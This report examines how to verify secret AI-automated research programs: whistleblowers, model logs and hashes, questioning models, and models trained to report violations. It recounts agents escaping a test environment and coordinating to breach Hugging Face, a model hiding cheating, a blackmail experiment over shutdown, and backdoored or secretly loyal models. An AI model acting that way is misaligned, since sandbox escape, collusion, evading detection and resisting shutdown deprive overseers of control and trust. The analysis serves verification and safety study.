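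A simple model shows how much the number of people could matter. If each of $n$ people independently has a probability $p$ of reporting the program in a given year, the chance that at least one does is:

$$P(\text{at least one report}) = 1 - (1-p)^n$$

Suppose $p$ is 0.5%. A program with 500 researchers then has a 92% chance of producing a report within a year. If AI systems do 90% of the work and only 50 researchers remain, the chance falls to 22%, and with 5 researchers it is 2.5%. These figures are probably too high for the smaller programs, because a state that needs only 50 people can pick the most loyal ones. If that lowered $p$ to 0.1%, the chance of a report from the 50 would be about 5%.

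On the other hand, each remaining insider may know more. Most people in the Manhattan Project saw only a small part of it. Someone supervising hundreds of AI agents might see results from the whole program, and could describe it almost as fully as Hussein Kamel described Iraq's. This is plausible, but there is no evidence for it yet. A state could give each supervisor only one part of the program, and supervisors who left the details to AI might know what the program was for without knowing how it worked or where all its chips were.

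Witnesses who knew more would be more valuable, but they wouldn't be more likely to come forward. For 50 people to give the same 92% chance of a report as 500, each would have to be about ten times as likely to talk.

Automated research would still need buildings, electricity and chips, which would add possible witnesses. Baker and colleagues list construction workers, maintenance staff, guards, suppliers, and people in finance and procurement. Most of them would know nothing about AI research, but might not need to. If an agreement required states to declare every large group of chips, an electrician could expose a violation just by reporting the address of an undeclared site.

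The electrician would be much less useful if the state hid the work inside a declared data center. The state would then have to deceive any monitoring equipment on the chips, which might take specialists in hardware security. One academic told Baker and colleagues that the United States had only 100 to 200 researchers in the field, and that the few groups very good at attacking hardware knew each other. Verifiers could offer most of the leading researchers a chance to report, but that would help only until AI systems could do the specialists' work too.

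### Human sources and AI-made noise

Mulligan argues that AI will make human sources more valuable to intelligence agencies. Suppose a government uses AI to produce ten fake telephone calls for every real one that matters. An agency that intercepts them all may be unable to tell which are real, but an insider who knows which conversations took place can pick them out. An insider could also reveal that AI wrote a missing scientist's latest papers.

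AI researchers may also have unusual reasons to talk. According to Mulligan, many potential sources have mixed feelings about their work, and some think the danger from AI matters far more than which country is ahead. The hope of making AI safer might persuade them to talk even if appeals to patriotism don't.

He acknowledges that his argument works only while people still have access to the secrets, and that intelligence from human sources as a whole becomes less valuable as fewer people have that access. One source inside a program of 50 people could be worth more than any source in a larger program, but would also be much harder to find and recruit. Meeting the source secretly would be harder too, because AI can search street camera recordings for patterns that human watchers would miss.

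AI also makes it easier to invent a story. A fabricator used to need a good memory and a talent for storytelling to keep up a false identity for years. Now a language model can supply names, organization charts and fresh details before each meeting, and other AI tools can produce matching photographs and documents. Someone with a story like Curveball's could now check it against public satellite pictures before telling it, and ask an AI system to look for other contradictions. A detailed and consistent story is therefore weaker evidence than it used to be, and a visit to the place it describes matters relatively more.

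### What the machines record

AI systems leave records of their work, including logs of their actions, the messages they send each other and the code they write. In a secret program, the state or a company working for it would run the computers and so control these records.

A break-in in July 2026 showed how much such records can contain. AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Two METR staff members and a contractor for Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, investigated and published METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They had six days on site at OpenAI, according to InfoQ's *Independent Investigation of Hugging Face Incident Reveals How Agents Collaborated and Behaved* (2026).

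Shivam reports in *How OpenAI's AI agents found a way to coordinate* that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Around 700 of them took part in the activity against Hugging Face. The investigators could work out which agents were giving the orders. One agent had issued about a tenth of the assignments posted while it was active, and in a sample of 30 agents' records, nine agents had received work that could be traced to it. Very few human organizations leave such a complete account of who told whom to do what. Historians still don't know, for example, whether Stalin saw Flerov's letter.

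The amount of material was also a problem, since one person reading a message or file a minute would need almost 1,200 hours to read 70,000 of them. METR used AI models to help, but its chief scientist, Hjalmar Wijk, said that the rogue agents' reasoning often swayed these models. The AI analysis was "very credulous", he said in The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*. Investigators can use a genuine log to prove that an agent wrote a sentence, but the sentence may still be false.

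METR also depended on OpenAI for access. The Indian Express reports that the company set the terms and limited the investigation to the week of the attack, although the episode had lasted two months. A state running a secret program would not grant even that much access. The break-in was harder to hide because, according to SC Media's *Dead drops in public*, Hugging Face's own security team detected, contained and disclosed it. A state whose agents attacked foreign companies would risk the same exposure, but a program that did only research might never have a victim to report it.

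Scher and Thiergart propose that states agree in advance to log any AI systems working on chips or AI algorithms, and to let a trusted verifier inspect the logs. In 2024 they rated this moderately feasible and expected it to take one to five years. A basic version could come sooner, but ensuring that the logs covered every running model might require new hardware.

Such an agreement could make the logs hard to rewrite. A hash is a short code that a computer calculates from a document, and changing the document changes the hash. If a state gave verifiers a hash of each day's log, they would learn nothing secret, but they could later tell whether anyone had altered the log. If inspectors had held hashes of Iraq's original delivery papers, Iraq could not have passed off the papers it "recreated" years later as the originals.

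A hash can't show whether the log was true to begin with. Verifiers could test that by giving the same model the same inputs in a data center that both sides trusted. Models often include some randomness, but Baker and colleagues think engineers can remove or record it, so that rerunning a true entry would give exactly the same output. If 1% of the entries were false and verifiers reran 300 chosen at random, they would have a 95% chance of catching at least one. This is a much better check than anyone has on a human witness's memory. But like any monitoring of chips, it works only on chips that verifiers know about.

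### Questioning the model

If inspectors could reach a model that had worked on the program, they could also ask it what it had done. They should judge its answers as they would a defector's, by considering what it could have known, whether anyone can check its claims, and why it might lie. They would also have to consider whether someone had trained it to give those answers.

A model may have very little information about the program it worked for. It has what it learned in training and what its operators tell it for a task, but it may not remember earlier tasks. Davidson and colleagues point out that AI systems usually have much less context than people and are easier to fool. If operators had falsely told a model that it was improving medical software, it could repeat that to inspectors without lying. Kamel knew which weapons he had ordered his staff to destroy, but a model that had written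 one piece of code might not have been told what the code was for. Inspectors would also have to make sure they were questioning the right model, which they could do by comparing a hash of its weights with one from the data center's records.

If the model's answers identified a hidden site, inspectors could go and check, as they did when the Iraqi engineer described the calutrons. Checking one copy of a model against another would be much less useful, because all the copies had the same training, and agreement among a thousand of them is no more evidence than one copy's answer. Asking the same question in many different ways is more promising, since some versions may expose a false story.

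Inspectors may eventually be able to examine the model's internal activity as well. Graves (2026), in *The Next Counterintelligence Problem Is Artificial*, describes a tool from Anthropic that translates some of this activity into ordinary language. It suggested that two Claude models believed they were being tested more often than their answers indicated. When one of them cheated on a training task, the tool showed it considering how to avoid detection. Graves, who teaches intelligence studies at The Citadel, a military college, compares a model's written answers with polygraph tests, which the Soviet spy Aldrich Ames passed while working at the CIA. The tool's translation is only partial, but nothing comparable exists for human defectors.

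A model might have something like a motive, even though it doesn't want asylum or a reward. In a 2025 experiment by Anthropic, Claude read the emails of a fictional company and threatened to expose an executive's affair unless he cancelled a plan to shut Claude down. Most of the 16 models Anthropic tested in similar situations showed some tendency to blackmail, though Graves reports that Anthropic later found a rate near zero for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic thinks Claude may have been following stories in its training data about AI systems that resist being switched off. Fiction also contains many secret laboratories, so a model that told an inspector it was a prisoner in one might be repeating a plot from those stories.

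The most serious objection to an AI system's testimony is that a state could train the system to lie. A human witness who was coached may later admit it, but a model might not remember its training. Davidson and colleagues warn that a leader could build AI systems with secret loyalties that passed every test. In 2025 they thought such lies were still basic and easy to discover, but they expected better AI to make them much harder to detect.

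A denial would therefore mean very little, because a model would probably deny a secret program whether or not there was one. A confession would be more informative, since a state has no reason to train its model to confess to a program that doesn't exist. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model confesses 10% of the time if there is a program and 1% of the time, by mistake, if there is none. A confession would then raise a 5% chance of a program to about 34%, while a denial would lower it only to 4.6%. But the inspectors would have to count the denials too. If there were no program, someone who asked the model 1,000 times could expect about ten false confessions, and could do a lot of harm by reporting only those.

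To find out where a model's answers came from, investigators need to see how its developers trained it. METR wants outside experts to be able to run the models involved in serious incidents and analyse their training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, but a state that had trained its model to lie would have good reason to refuse such access.

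### AI systems trained to report violations

States could also agree to train their AI systems to expose cheating. Baker and colleagues mention requiring every automated AI engineer to refuse to help with a violation and try to report it. Scher and Thiergart discuss a similar rule that models not help anyone break international agreements. They estimate that this could take from one year to a hundred, with a question mark after the hundred. It is hard partly because an agreement's rules may change, so a model would have to accept legitimate changes without letting its operators trick it into accepting false ones.

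A state could also undo the training by secretly retraining the model or building in a password that switched the rule off. Scher and Thiergart note that most research on preventing this assumes an attacker with less than 1% of the computing power used for the original training, whereas a state might be willing to spend more than the original training cost. Baker and colleagues reply that whoever removed the rule could become a whistleblower. This is true, but a state might need to trust only one or two engineers.

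Even a model that followed the rule would need a way to send its report. A hidden data center might have no outside connection, and its operators could block or delete messages before anyone abroad saw them.

False reports could be a problem even in countries that kept the agreement. Suppose a company's 30,000 agents each do ten tasks a day and wrongly report a violation once in every 100,000 tasks. Verifiers would receive about three false reports a day, or nearly 1,100 a year, from that company alone. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues allows at most 20 challenge inspections a year in any one country.
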